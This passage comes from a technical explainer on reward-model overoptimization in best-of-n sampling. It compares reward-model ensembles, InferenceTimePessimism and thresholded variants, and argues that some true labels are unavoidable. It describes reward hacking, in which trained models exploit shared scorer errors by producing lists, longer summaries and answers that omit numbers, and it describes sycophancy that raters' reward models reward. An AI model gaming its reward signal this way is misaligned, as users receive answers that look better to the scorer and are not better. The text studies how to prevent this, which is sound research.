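Their experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and 44-million-parameter proxies. In one version, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. At n = 12,500, using the combined scores gave a final gold score about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when no labels were flipped, and about 75% higher when they were. Up to that n, they found no overoptimization with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scores, but they did find it with the mean when labels were flipped. Four or five reward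 models were enough to get most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained model would share its mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each.

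All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two built from different pretrained models disagreed on the best of the same 16 answers more than half the time. On Reddit posts, summaries selected by the largest single reward models beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time on average. Combining five reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and combining five built from different pretrained models raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may inflate all three figures. A separate judge, PaLM 2, also rated the combined models above single ones.

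Shared errors limit what any number of reward models can achieve. If each model's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of k models is:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more models can't cut it below 50%. If all the models make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the variance between their scores doesn't reveal it.

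Eisenstein and colleagues found several mistakes of this kind when they used combined reward models for reinforcement learning. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training, roughly half of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid. The researchers didn't look for these patterns under best-of-n, which keeps answers closer to the original model but would favor the same features.

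The worst-case rule can also fail when reward models' scores have different baselines. Training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so a model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by any constant. If one model scores every answer 10 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, and the worst-case rule depends on that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centered on zero.

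Pretraining five models is too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper methods, such as putting several output layers on one model or averaging the weights of several reward models. However, these methods start from a single pretrained model, so they probably keep more of its errors.

### Is best-of-n itself the problem?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible method even with a perfectly chosen n. This is compatible with the proof by Sriraman and Block, mentioned earlier, that best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, because the two proofs use different measures of success and error.

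Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward, and the scorer's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on ordinary answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. The scorer could overrate 1% of answers by 0.1, or one answer in 10,000 by a full point, since 0.0001 × 1² = 0.01². In the second case, about 63% of the time, best-of-10,000 would return a worthless answer that scores as perfect. In general, best-of-n can lose roughly √n · ε of true reward this way.

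A small n avoids this loss but may miss good answers. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best choice of n, the loss can shrink only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an error ε of 0.001 would allow a loss of 0.01 under best-of-n and 0.001 under the best possible method.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's original probability by:

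max(0, (r − c) / β)

Here r is the score, β is the degree of caution, and the software chooses c so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three equally likely answers score 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5, c is 0 and the multipliers are 0, 1 and 2, so the method returns the middle-scoring answer with probability 1/3 and the highest-scoring answer with probability 2/3.

The software estimates c from n sampled answers, then uses rejection sampling to draw from the new distribution. Increasing n makes this more exact but doesn't strengthen the selection, so the top answer in the example becomes only twice as likely as before, however large n is. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, so rejection sampling needs far fewer draws than with the exp(reward/β) target.

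Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on several models and benchmarks. These are some of the changes in GSM8K accuracy, relative to ordinary sampling:

| Language model and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

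The method prevented harm from OASST, the weaker reward model, but with Mistral-7B it lost part of the gain from a better reward model. Yu and colleagues also call the method too conservative. Huang and colleagues' comparison favors the method because they chose the best β but didn't tune n. They acknowledge that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well on these tasks, as their theory predicts when every answer is either right or wrong.

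Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate, judged by true quality rather than by the scorer, and measure the scorer's error by how often it misranks two ordinary answers. Under these definitions, the loss from errors is at most roughly n times that error rate.

Win rate and average reward differ mainly in how much a rare, very bad answer counts. Suppose a selected answer is one point better than an ordinary answer 99% of the time and 200 points worse 1% of the time. Selection then has a 99% win rate but lowers the average reward by about one point.

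For ordinary chat, the assumptions of Sriraman and Block fit practice better, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate chat models by win rate. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, even though doubling every score wouldn't change which answer best-of-n returns. For safety, the average reward is more informative than win rate, because one answer that helps someone build a weapon matters far more than one dull summary. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the two measures agree, and so do the papers' conclusions.

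The guarantee for best-of-n is weak with today's scorers. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences ordered 66% to 80% of test pairs correctly. Some of the errors reflect disagreement between raters, but with a pairwise error of 20%, the bound on the loss exceeds 100% by n = 5, which makes it uninformative. Best-of-n might still work well at a much larger n, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

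According to both papers, a large n makes reward hacking more likely. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws n answers and returns a random one from the top n/M. As n grows, this approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of all answers. The threshold rule of Beirami and colleagues produces the same distribution.

In Wahi's five-answer example, the average true quality is 0.68 with best-of-8 and 0.10 with best-of-1,000. The variant with M = 8 approaches 0.73 as n grows. With M = 64 it approaches only 0.30, so the developer has to tune M instead of n. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when n doesn't need to be large.

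### Why some true labels are unavoidable

Without true labels, any method for limiting overoptimization depends on an assumption about where the scorer errs. Suppose two tasks have identical scores and model probabilities, but the top 1% of answers by score are excellent for one task and worthless for the other. Best-of-1,000 would work very well on the first task and very badly on the second, and no calculation using only scores and samples could distinguish them. Caution depends on the assumption that errors occur on unfamiliar answers, and combined reward models depend on the assumption that errors cause disagreement. Refusal-gated decoding uses no reward model, but it still depends on the assumption that the refusals under greedy decoding are worth keeping.

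Sycophancy can violate the first two assumptions at once. Flattery is common in ordinary answers, so it looks familiar, and reward models trained on the same raters may all reward it. A developer would have to label selected answers for flattery directly.

Labels are most useful on the winning responses at a few values of n, but detecting a small decline in quality takes many labels. If 70% of the winners are good, 300 labels give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,000. The developer also has to repeat the check after changing the language model, the scorer or the kind of prompt, since each can change the value of n at which quality starts to fall.
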